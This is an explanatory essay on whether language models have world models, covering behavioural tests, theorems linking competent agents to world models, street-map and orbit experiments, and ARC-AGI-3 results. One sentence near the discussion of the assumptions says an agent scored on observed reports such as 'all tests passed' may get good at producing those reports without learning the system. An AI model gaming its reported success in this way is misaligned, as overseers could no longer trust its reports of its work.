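Grzankowski argues that behavioural tests are the wrong method for deciding whether language models are intelligent. He criticises a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 novel tasks, partly inspired by psychology, and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. He calls this approach black-box interpretability because the researchers studied only the model's inputs and outputs.

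One of Grzankowski's objections is that psychologists' tests depend on background knowledge. When a child correctly predicts where someone will look for hidden cookies, we conclude that she has worked out what the other person believes. Grzankowski says this conclusion is justified because we know from evolutionary biology and neuroscience that the child is very like an adult who passes the test by thinking. The same reasoning supports, less strongly, our conclusions about a crow that bends a piece of straw to fish food out of a bottle. We know of no such similarity between people and GPT-4, which runs on silicon and has learned from an enormous amount of text. In Bayesian terms, we start with much higher odds that the child works out what others believe, so the same test result justifies more confidence about her than about GPT-4.

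Grzankowski also objects that a system can do the right thing by an unintelligent process. He cites research on how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes a certain kind of sentence. In one example, John and Mary go shopping, John gives some milk to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, Mary. A person might work this out from knowing that people don't usually give things to themselves. The researchers found that GPT-2 Small instead lists the names so far, drops any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Grzankowski sees this as mechanical pattern matching, and nobody could have identified the process from the answer "Mary".

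Grzankowski is right that tests designed for children don't automatically work for language models, and that looking inside a model can settle questions its answers leave open. But he goes too far in calling the black-box method "wrongheaded". As he acknowledges, the investigators of Clever Hans never looked inside the horse. They thought of a rival explanation and tested him in conditions where it predicted a different result. The same method could work for GPT-2 Small. Suppose the model had to complete the sentence "John and Mary went to the shops, and John was thirsty, so the shopkeeper gave a bottle of milk to". The sensible answer is "John", but a system that relied only on the rule of dropping the repeated name would answer "Mary".

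Behavioural tests can eliminate a rival rule only if someone has already thought of it. Internal evidence can also reveal rules that researchers haven't imagined, because it is much easier to think of a rule after seeing the network's parts at work. For the leading commercial models, though, outsiders usually have only behavioural tests.

### Failing without lacking the ability

A wrong answer can also mislead. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because she is nervous. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) complain in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers routinely warn against inferring competence from a language model's successes but rarely warn against inferring incompetence from its failures. They describe three ways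 a model can fail at something it is able to do.

Some tests demand a skill beyond the one they are meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied whether language models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". They could ask a model which sentence is better English or compare the probabilities it gives to the two. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because the model doesn't have to state a judgement about grammar. Van Duijn and colleagues make a similar point about tests of understanding other minds. A model without instruction training may be unable to answer in the required format, yet give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

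A model may also answer wrongly because it has too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental network that can repeat part of its internal calculation as many times as researchers choose. It had to complete a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who needs larger jars because something is too big. After a few repetitions, the network's preferred answer was "jars". After more, it was "glow sticks", which is correct. Researchers who tested it with only a few repetitions would have recorded a failure of common sense.

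Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. Researchers trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. At one stage of training, a network already contained a general method for these sums but still did badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with it. Its scores improved once further training had removed the memorised answers.

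These explanations could excuse any failure, so they need evidence of their own. Someone who blames the format should show that changing it raises the score without giving away the answer. It can be hard to tell whether a change gives away the answer. In one study, people did better than language models at sentences with clauses nested inside each other, but only the people had received training. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The examples may have revealed an ability the models already had, or they may have taught the models part of what the test was meant to measure, and the same is true of the training people received.

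The standard used to judge language models can also be unfair. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other creatures and machines against an inflated view of human ability. For example, a critic may demand near-perfect grammar from a language model while dismissing people's mistakes as slips.

Millière and Rathkopf also reject the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it reaches the right answer by a method people don't use. A network that has learned a general way of adding can add, however strange its method is, but one that relies on a giant table of sums can't, because it will fail on any sum missing from the table. By this standard, the problem with GPT-2 Small's rule about names is that it gives the wrong answer when the shopkeeper hands John the milk, not that people use a different method.

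## Is there a proof that capable behaviour requires a world model?

The best-known early attempt to prove that capable behaviour requires a world model came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that to regulate successfully and efficiently, a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings. More than 1,700 works cite the paper, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but people still dispute whether it proves the claim in its title.

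### The good regulator theorem

A regulator responds to changes in a system so as to keep some outcome steady, as a dam keeper does when he opens a gate because the river is rising. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome z,

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as it becomes less predictable. A regulator is optimal if no other achieves a lower entropy. By this measure, a keeper who always leaves the reservoir empty is as good as one who always leaves it full.

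The proof relies on the fact that nobody can improve on an optimal keeper. If he sometimes responded to the same state of the river in ways that led to different water levels, he could make the levels more predictable by favouring one of those responses. So all his responses to a given state must lead to the same level, and he can do just as well with only one of them. Conant and Ashby call the resulting mapping from each state to a single response a model of the river.

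The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. A keeper who has two levers for the same gate and picks one at random controls the water perfectly, but he has no fixed response to each state and so isn't a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators and call them "unnecessarily complex".

Their definition of a model is a bigger problem. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that the mapping could assign the same response to every state. If an overflow channel keeps a river's water level constant, a keeper who does nothing is an optimal regulator and, by this definition, a model of the river, even if he can't predict anything about it.

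John Wentworth writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the original paper on the theorem may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. In his repaired version, a regulator must build an internal model because of a bottleneck in the information available to it. Li and colleagues took inspiration from the original theorem but think its premises are very unlikely to hold for real neural networks.

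### Agents that adapt to change

Later theorems assume much more than a steady outcome. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study agents, which are systems that make decisions to achieve something. An agent's policy is the rule that determines its decision in each situation. They prove that if an agent makes good decisions under a large enough range of interventions on its environment, anyone who knows its policies can work out an approximate causal model of that environment.

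The two models of rain in Murcia show how this works. A forecaster scores a point for each month it correctly predicts as "rain" or "dry", and it learns that the bishop will now order prayers every month. If prayer causes rain, as in model A, the chance of rain becomes 0.6 and the best forecast is "rain". If drought causes both the prayers and the rain, as in model B, the chance is 0.4 and the best forecast is "dry". If the forecaster is good, we can therefore infer from its forecast which model is right.

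A researcher can also find the exact chance of rain under the bishop's order, p, by mixing in a second intervention. Aircraft seed the clouds in a randomly chosen fraction q of the months, which makes rain certain in those months. The overall chance of rain is then

q + (1 − q)p,

and a perfect forecaster switches from "dry" to "rain" when this passes one half. If the switch comes at q = 1/6, p must be 0.4. Richens and Everitt use switching points like this one to reconstruct all the causal links and probabilities among the variables that affect the agent's score.

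If the agent is imperfect, the reconstruction is only approximate. When the agent's regret (the average score it loses compared with the best policy) is small, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good policies under these interventions.

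This theorem is about causal models in Pearl's sense, but its assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable that matters, including those it can't observe. Its decisions must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers a weather forecaster but not a farmer who irrigates a field. The theorem also doesn't explain where the agent would get its causal information, which records of prayer and rain alone wouldn't supply.

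### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues let the agent act on its environment and ask how well it achieves different goals. The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). They define a world model as these transition probabilities, so it is closer to a simulator than to a map.

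The agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and it always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a sequence might be to get to the kitchen at some point and then turn on the dishwasher in the next step. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

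Under these assumptions, a researcher can estimate every transition probability from the policy alone, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The recovery procedure makes the agent choose between two bets. Imagine a farm robot that starts an old pump by pulling a cord, which works 30% of the time. The researcher gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- It flashes its lamp now, and the pump then starts on at most k of the next 100 pulls.
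- It sounds its horn now, and the pump then starts on more than k of the next 100 pulls.

The robot can't influence how often the pump starts, so it can only pick the more likely option. The researcher repeats the question with increasing values of k and looks only at the robot's first action. A perfect robot sounds its horn until k reaches 30, the median number of starts, and then switches to the lamp. Dividing 30 by 100 gives an estimate of 0.3.

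Each pull involves two sub-goals, reaching the pump and pulling the cord, and then getting the required result. With the lamp or horn at the beginning, the depth is 201. If the robot's failure rate is at most 0.1, the error is at most

√[2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ (200 × 0.9)] ≈ 0.048,

so the estimate must lie between about 0.25 and 0.35. Even with a failure rate of 0.9 the error is at most 0.145. But the guarantee is of little use for rare events. If the cord snaps on one pull in a thousand, the possible error is about 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself. A robot that treated snapping as impossible could still meet the requirement.

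The theorem is less surprising given the goals it uses. Choosing well between the lamp and the horn requires information about how likely the pump is to start, so assuming that the agent is competent already assumes much of the conclusion. Richens and colleagues reply, in effect, that their proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that other sets would probably work too.

### Why one-step agents escape

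Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. If the agent's goal is to have the pump running in the next step, it needs to know only whether pulling the cord is more likely to work than pressing a button. Chances of 30% and 20% lead to the same choice as chances of 90% and 80%.

A one-step goal also can't make the agent commit to either an event or its failure. If either a running pump or a stopped pump satisfies the goal, the agent succeeds whatever it does. In the longer goals, the agent uses the lamp or the horn to commit to one of the two results before it knows which will occur.

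### What the experiments add

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and five actions. At the greatest depth tested, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for agents that had learned from 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure still worked well for the more experienced ones.

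However, the researchers had designed these agents to learn an explicit model of the environment and plan with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that an agent built without a model would learn one.

Even a perfect set of transition probabilities can leave causal questions unanswered. Suppose the pump and a warning light always come on in the same step. The robot can achieve its goals without knowing whether the pump turns on the light or the light's circuit turns on the pump, but it would need to know if somebody cut the wire between them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

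### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, as language models usually do when generating text, and it doesn't have to see the true state of its environment.

Random choices make the estimate less accurate. For the pump, with 100 pulls and a failure rate of 0.1, the maximum error rises from 0.048 to about 0.074. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the lamp and the horn always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices contain no information about the pump.

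For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The researcher can ask the robot to choose between one successful pull and several failures in a row. If it prefers one success to four failures in a row, but prefers three failures in a row to one success, then for a perfect robot

(1 − p)⁴ ≤ p ≤ (1 − p)³,

which puts p between about 0.28 and 0.32. Two questions have narrowed it down almost as far as anyone could wish.

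The result about hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the agent has unlimited time, so it can achieve these goals by choosing its first action well and then moving at random. It may achieve a goal without ever knowing it. A time penalty might make the theorem false. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying environment.

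### Is a recoverable model a model inside?

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model. It doesn't establish that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, or what the agent knows. A lookup table with the same policy would also pass the test.

The size of the table was an objection for open conversation, but it isn't one here. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 either-or questions about each, a table of the correct first actions needs 200,000 entries. Each entry is one of two actions, so the table would take up 25 kilobytes. Another small table could store how to get from each state to every other. The two tables would satisfy the competence requirement for all the goals that the procedure uses, and a researcher could recover the transition probabilities from them.

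Similarly, anyone could draw the railway diagram from the clerk's list of journeys, but that doesn't show that the clerk has or uses one.

A network's activations determine its policy, so Richens and colleagues infer that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model. But the recovery procedure may need thousands of separate questions, each producing different activations. Li and colleagues also require a simple function that reads the state of the world off the activations, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

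### What an observer can read into a doorstop

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of Conant and Ashby's slogan that applies to every successful regulator. Their result also shows that such a slogan need not mean much, because the model in their theorem is something an observer may attribute to the system.

A thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 22 degrees, with the room always between 19 and 21 degrees when the heating is on and between 20 and 22 when it is off. An observer can then interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 21 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 20 and 22. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned in this way always change consistently as the system receives new input, although the system may forget some of what it has learned. They also prove that a system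 stays within its target range if and only if an observer can interpret it as having such beliefs and always believing that it is within the range.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state. The observer assigns it a single unchanging belief, that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as she rules out suspects. They don't offer a measure of how trivial an interpretation is.

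If a language model performs a task successfully, an observer may be able to describe it as having a model of its environment, but the same is true of a doorstop. The description becomes informative when the attributed beliefs depend in detail on the system's inner states. Richens and colleagues' theorem avoids this triviality because it recovers probabilities that are true of the environment, but it assumes far more competence.

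### Do language models meet the assumptions?

A language model that only predicts text has no goals, so the theorem about goals doesn't apply to it. When a developer runs it as an agent, its policy maps a goal and a history to an action, as the theorem requires, but the other assumptions are harder to meet.

The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. A language model that works with email and files can't unsend a message and may be unable to restore a file it has deleted. The proof also assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same, but people update websites and software while the agent is using them.

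The competence requirement is stricter than a high average score. If the agent cannot achieve one of the required goals that a better agent could, its maximum failure rate is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The experiments suggest that a low average failure rate may be enough, but the agents they tested had explicit models.

Most real tasks also let an agent learn as it goes. A language model that repairs a program by trial and error can finish a long task without knowing beforehand what each change will do. But the farm robot can't use trial and error, because it has to choose between the lamp and the horn before its first pull.

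Finally, developers often define success by what the model can observe, such as a report that all tests passed, so Cifuentes's remark about observed goals applies. An agent may get very good at producing such reports without learning about parts of the system the tests don't cover.

So the theorems don't show that any current language model has a world model. They make a world model more plausible where a language model reliably pursues long goals in a small, stable environment, especially if it has to commit to a course of action before it can experiment. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't prove that current language models have one either, because nobody has shown that a language model makes good decisions under all the interventions the theorem requires.

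### How far behaviour fixes beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume rather than prove that an AI system has a causal world model. They also assume that the system chooses whatever its model predicts will work best, and that the model is right about the effects of the system's decisions in the environment where people have observed it. They prove that even under these assumptions, the system's behaviour in that environment may not reveal what it will do elsewhere.

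In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Doctors then consider using it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree about everything in the original setting but disagree about the new patients. Their equations give these rates of recovery:

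| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A, original patients | 40% | 40% |
| Treatment B, original patients | 60% | 60% |
| Treatment A, with the second drug | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B, with the second drug | 80% | 40% |

The AI gives the original patients treatment B with either model. With the second drug, it would still choose B if it had model 1, but switch to A if it had model 2. More observations of the original patients wouldn't help, because the models agree about them completely.

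Sometimes the original data do rule out a choice. In this simple case, an observer can be sure that the AI won't choose treatment A for the new patients only if

P(z and recovery | B) + P(z and no recovery | A) > 1,

where z is the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Only 40% of the original patients had that blood pressure, so the two terms could add up to at most 0.8, whatever the results of treatment had been. Prediction is easier when the new situation was already common in the old setting, or when the AI's model is also known to be right about experiments in other settings. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing.

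Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the original setting. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group, such as another race or gender. They prove that no amount of behaviour in the original setting can show that the AI thinks its decisions are unfair by this standard, or even close to fair.

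These results are compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which assumes a researcher can see the agent's policies under a very large range of interventions. Bellot and colleagues' observer has seen the AI in one setting and wants to predict its behaviour in another. If doctors watched the AI treat patients who take the second drug, in a trial or a simulation, they would know which treatment it chooses for those patients, but they might have to repeat this for a third drug.

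## Which behavioural tests can tell a world model from a set of shortcuts?

Like the doctors in Bellot and colleagues' example, testers need cases where a world model and a set of shortcuts would give different answers.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a program with no world model can score almost perfectly on a popular test, which checks whether a network trained on records of a game predicts legal moves. They imagine a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the game, breaks the rules only when it picks a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

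### Two routes to the same corner

To fix this, they compare longer continuations across different histories. For example, a small town has four avenues running north to south and three streets running east to west, all two-way. A taxi starts in the south-west corner, where First Avenue meets First Street.

| Route so far | Where the taxi is | Can it go east? | Can it go east twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
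| north, east | Second Avenue, Second Street | yes | yes |
| east, north | Second Avenue, Second Street | yes | yes |
| east, east, north | Third Avenue, Second Street | yes | no |

If two taxi routes end at the same corner, the taxi can continue in the same ways after either one. A network that has a map of the town and uses it should therefore allow the same continuations after both routes. Vafa and colleagues call this property compression. A network that relies on which directions tend to follow others may treat the two routes differently.

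The third route ends at a different corner, but a single turn can't show this, because the taxi can go in any direction from either corner. The difference appears only when the taxi tries to go east twice. A network with a map should accept two moves east from the corner on Second Avenue and reject them from the one on Third. Vafa and colleagues call this "distinction".

They applied both tests to networks that had learned to give directions between places in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. The places came from records of taxi rides. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying simulated traffic, and a third from random routes.

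| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction (recall) | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid journeys without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid journeys, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid journeys, 10% chance of a detour at each turn | 8% | 3% | 100% |

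The network trained on the shortest routes navigated very well by ordinary standards. On journeys that were not in its training data, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But it usually failed to treat two routes to the same place alike.

This network's low score for distinction partly reflects that it learned to avoid detours. The tests count a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%, and the shortest routes never include a turn away from the destination, so a network that has learned this will rule out many legal turns. That explanation doesn't apply to the network trained on random routes, which told different places apart almost perfectly but failed the compression test half the time. That test is strict, though, since one mismatch among 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail.

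The detours are easier to interpret. At each turn, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The shortest routes in the training data had about 40 tokens on average. If the test journeys were similar, the chance of at least one detour, at 1% per turn, was about

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33.

The network failed on 31% of these journeys, so it probably failed on nearly every journey that included a detour. A driver with a map would have found another route. The network trained on random routes also found other routes, completing 97% of its journeys even when the chance of a detour was 50%.

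### Drawing the map

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that a network's directions imply. They collected 6,400 journeys from the network trained on random routes, and an algorithm traced them on the real map, adding an invented street only when a direction matched no real one. The resulting Manhattan had flyovers that don't exist and streets labelled north-west that ran east. As a control, they inserted random mistakes into correct directions at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those was much closer to the real one, which indicates that the network's mistakes were not random.

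Alternatively, the network may have had a fairly accurate map but sometimes tracked its position incorrectly. A driver with a perfect map who has miscounted the blocks will also try to turn into streets that aren't there. This explanation would fit the network's success with detours.

A network can pass these tests. One trained on randomly generated games of Othello scored 98% on compression and 100% on distinction, while one trained on championship games scored 0% and 27%. Both networks had done well on the older tests, but only the first kept making legal moves after Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves with others. Random games include positions that no sensible player would reach, so a network has to track the board to predict which moves are legal in them. Ordinary text is more like the championship games, because people write most of it for a purpose and leave out what doesn't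 serve that purpose.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 2" leaves the same arrangements open as "Bob is two seats away from Cal", so the same further statements are possible after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but it treated such equivalent descriptions alike only 21% of the time. Here too, a comparison counted as a failure if the answers differed on even one of five further statements. If the differences were independent, differing on about a quarter of the statements would be enough to produce that score, though that is still a high rate for a puzzle with six possible arrangements.

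### From orbits to forces

Another kind of test examines what a network assumes when it learns something new from a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) begin *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton explained those orbits by a force that also governs cannonballs and tides. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that both models worked well on the original task, but that Newton's ideas could generalise to new tasks.

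The researchers trained a network on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error at all. In Andreas's terms it was at least a very good orrery. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the strength of that force is

F = G m₁m₂ ÷ r²,

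where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had been predicting orbits by means of masses and distances, it should have needed only a few examples to get the forces right.

Vafa and colleagues gave the model the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. For one sample of systems, the formula made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Four other samples each gave a different formula, also nonsensical. When the researchers gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

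The network could not have inferred a planet's mass from positions alone, because the mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. But this doesn't explain the errors about our own solar system, because there the researchers had scaled the forces so that the planet's mass dropped out. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions depend on both masses, and again found a wrong law.

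The network could predict orbits without representing forces because each position follows closely from the ones before it. Newton's law explains why the planets move as they do, but training never required the network to explain their motion. Accurate orbit predictions would not have revealed whether the network was simulating the forces or only reproducing the motion, as an orrery does.

When the researchers further trained an Othello network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The network seemed to recover as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. This fits Yildirim and Paul's proposal that a network represents only as much of the world as its training rewards.

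Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on heuristics specific to each task, but some of their results are more favourable to the networks. One of the Othello networks had evidently learned something about the board from predicting moves. It then learned to judge which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an identical network that had not first learned to predict moves.

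Only a small part of the study concerned language models. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received the positions of a planet at 450 points on its orbit and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't say that the force values were forces. Most of the results were poor, although all three models could state Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

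### One theory or several?

A person who uses one model to answer different questions should give consistent answers. If the answers conflict, at least some of them didn't come from that model, even if each looks sensible by itself. In 2025, cognitive scientists who questioned language models about everyday situations found that the models sometimes gave a right answer for a wrong reason, as GPT-4 did when it picked the working pulleys. But people also explain their choices badly, so a stated reason is weak evidence in either direction, and it is safer to compare answers with each other.

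Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o has a theory of mind, which psychologists define as using a causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. In the first set of questions, Jason is standing next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. GPT-4o was told which fruit Jason likes and what he thinks is in each container, and had to predict which container he would open. Its predictions agreed well with those of a program that weighs Jason's desires, his beliefs and the effort of walking.

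The researchers then moved the same problem to a film festival. A film starting in five minutes replaced the box, one starting in 90 minutes replaced the basket, and action and romance replaced apples and oranges. Each question about fruit had an exact counterpart about films, so applying a single theory to both should have produced matching answers. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings was only 0.48. It was 0.78 when the model had to infer beliefs from actions, but 0.18 when it had to infer desires.

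Another test is whether GPT-4o's inferences fit its predictions within each setting. Suppose GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he likes oranges. If it is then told that Jason likes oranges and has the same beliefs as before, it should predict that he will walk to the basket. GPT-4o often failed this test, which doesn't assume that its theory resembles a human one.

The case against a single theory is fairly strong, but weaker than the numbers make it look. The two settings have the same logic, but waiting 85 minutes for a better film is not obviously like walking 50 steps for a better piece of fruit. Muchovej and colleagues deliberately did not use people's answers as the standard, so it is unclear how close to perfect people would have come. They also conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are "unrelated", but imperfect agreement is not enough to show that. They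 tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024.

### Games without instructions

These tests all use subjects that the testers already understand, such as streets, orbits and fruit. Text about those subjects is also common, so a language model may answer from memory. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, tried to avoid this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games it invented. The games come without instructions, so a player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out the goal and then reach it. Later levels add new rules.

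In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. A program can win many simple games by trying everything, but counting actions gives it a low score if it wins that way. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that in an earlier competition with six of the games, a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game.

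Harvey's (2026) *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reported that the leading language models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. Slightly newer models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models, and describes what went wrong in 160 recorded games. Most often, a model identified what a button did but not what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth action how to turn a bucket and dip it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern it was supposed to paint.

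Opus also won a level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that clicking teleported its character, because the level was so forgiving. The next level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept clicking on the targets and made no progress. A tester who had seen only the first level would have concluded that Opus understood the game.

Some of the low scores were due to the test set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard set-up deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and some brief notes. In long games it lost the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. People don't forget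 their plans after every move, so the standard set-up measured something besides the ability it was meant to test.

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that preserves reasoning. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up. Many smaller or cheaper models released that autumn still scored below 10%, so the result applies to a few systems, not to language models in general.

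### What success at ARC-AGI-3 supports

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its human standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. When its reasoning was preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of the levels, so it cannot have won by trying everything. It is also unlikely to have won by luck or with false theories, as Opus did, since such theories tend to fail when a later level adds a rule.

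The notes that GPT-6 Astra kept during the games are further evidence. They recorded where objects were, which control moved which part, and what had to happen in what order. One note gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, which way the player was facing, and that the player was carrying nothing. When ARC Prize let the model write and run programs, it built a small simulation of one maze game, added rules for fights and moving guards as it met them, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This is close to what Craik meant by trying out an action on a small-scale model, although much of this model was in files rather than in the network.

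ARC Prize says that the test required players to form causal world models and that GPT-6 Astra "clears this bar". The claim seems reasonable for these games. The model learned what its actions did, which is interventional knowledge in Pearl's sense, and used that knowledge to plan action sequences in levels it had never seen.

Several other explanations could still account for at least part of the scores. Developers may have trained their models on large numbers of similar games, including the 25 that ARC Prize has made public. A model could then have a stock of typical rules about keys, mirrors and patrols, and would only need to recognise which of them applied. That would be less impressive as learning. But a player who has correctly identified the rules of a game and can plan with them has a model of that game, wherever she first learned them.

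It is harder to say how far the result extends. As ARC Prize points out, the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, while the real world is complicated and open-ended. A player can also usually see the whole situation, press a button and find out at once what it does, but nobody can learn what causes droughts that way. Success at these games shows that a system can build a model when it can explore easily, but not that it already has a model of the world its training text describes.

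ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't directly test whether a player's model of a game is coherent. To test this, testers could stop a winning player and ask what would happen if it pressed buttons in an order it has never tried. They could also bring it to the same position along two different routes, as Vafa and colleagues did, or change one rule without warning. A player with a model of the game should revise everything that depends on that rule and nothing else.

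### Marcus's argument from failures

Marcus draws the opposite conclusion from the mistakes language models made up to the summer of 2025. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things in some part of the world. An ant has one, because it tracks its position as it wanders and can go straight home. He argues that language models have no world model and that "everything that they do is through mimicry".

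Marcus's main example is chess. A language model can play the opening from memory, because thousands of recorded games begin in the same way. After a dozen moves or so, the position is usually new and a player has to know where the pieces are. Language models begin to make illegal moves at this point. ChatGPT correctly explained to Marcus that a queen can't jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game with one of his readers. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist, got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves after as few as four moves.

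This test is well designed because memory and a model of the board lead to different results in the middle of the game. Marcus's other examples vary in quality. In a game of noughts and crosses with the letters y and z, Grok 3 lost in four moves and didn't detect that the game was over, which suggests that it wasn't tracking the board. ChatGPT's claim that the American actor Harry Shearer is British, which Marcus also cites, is weaker evidence, since someone with an excellent model of the world can misremember where an actor was born.

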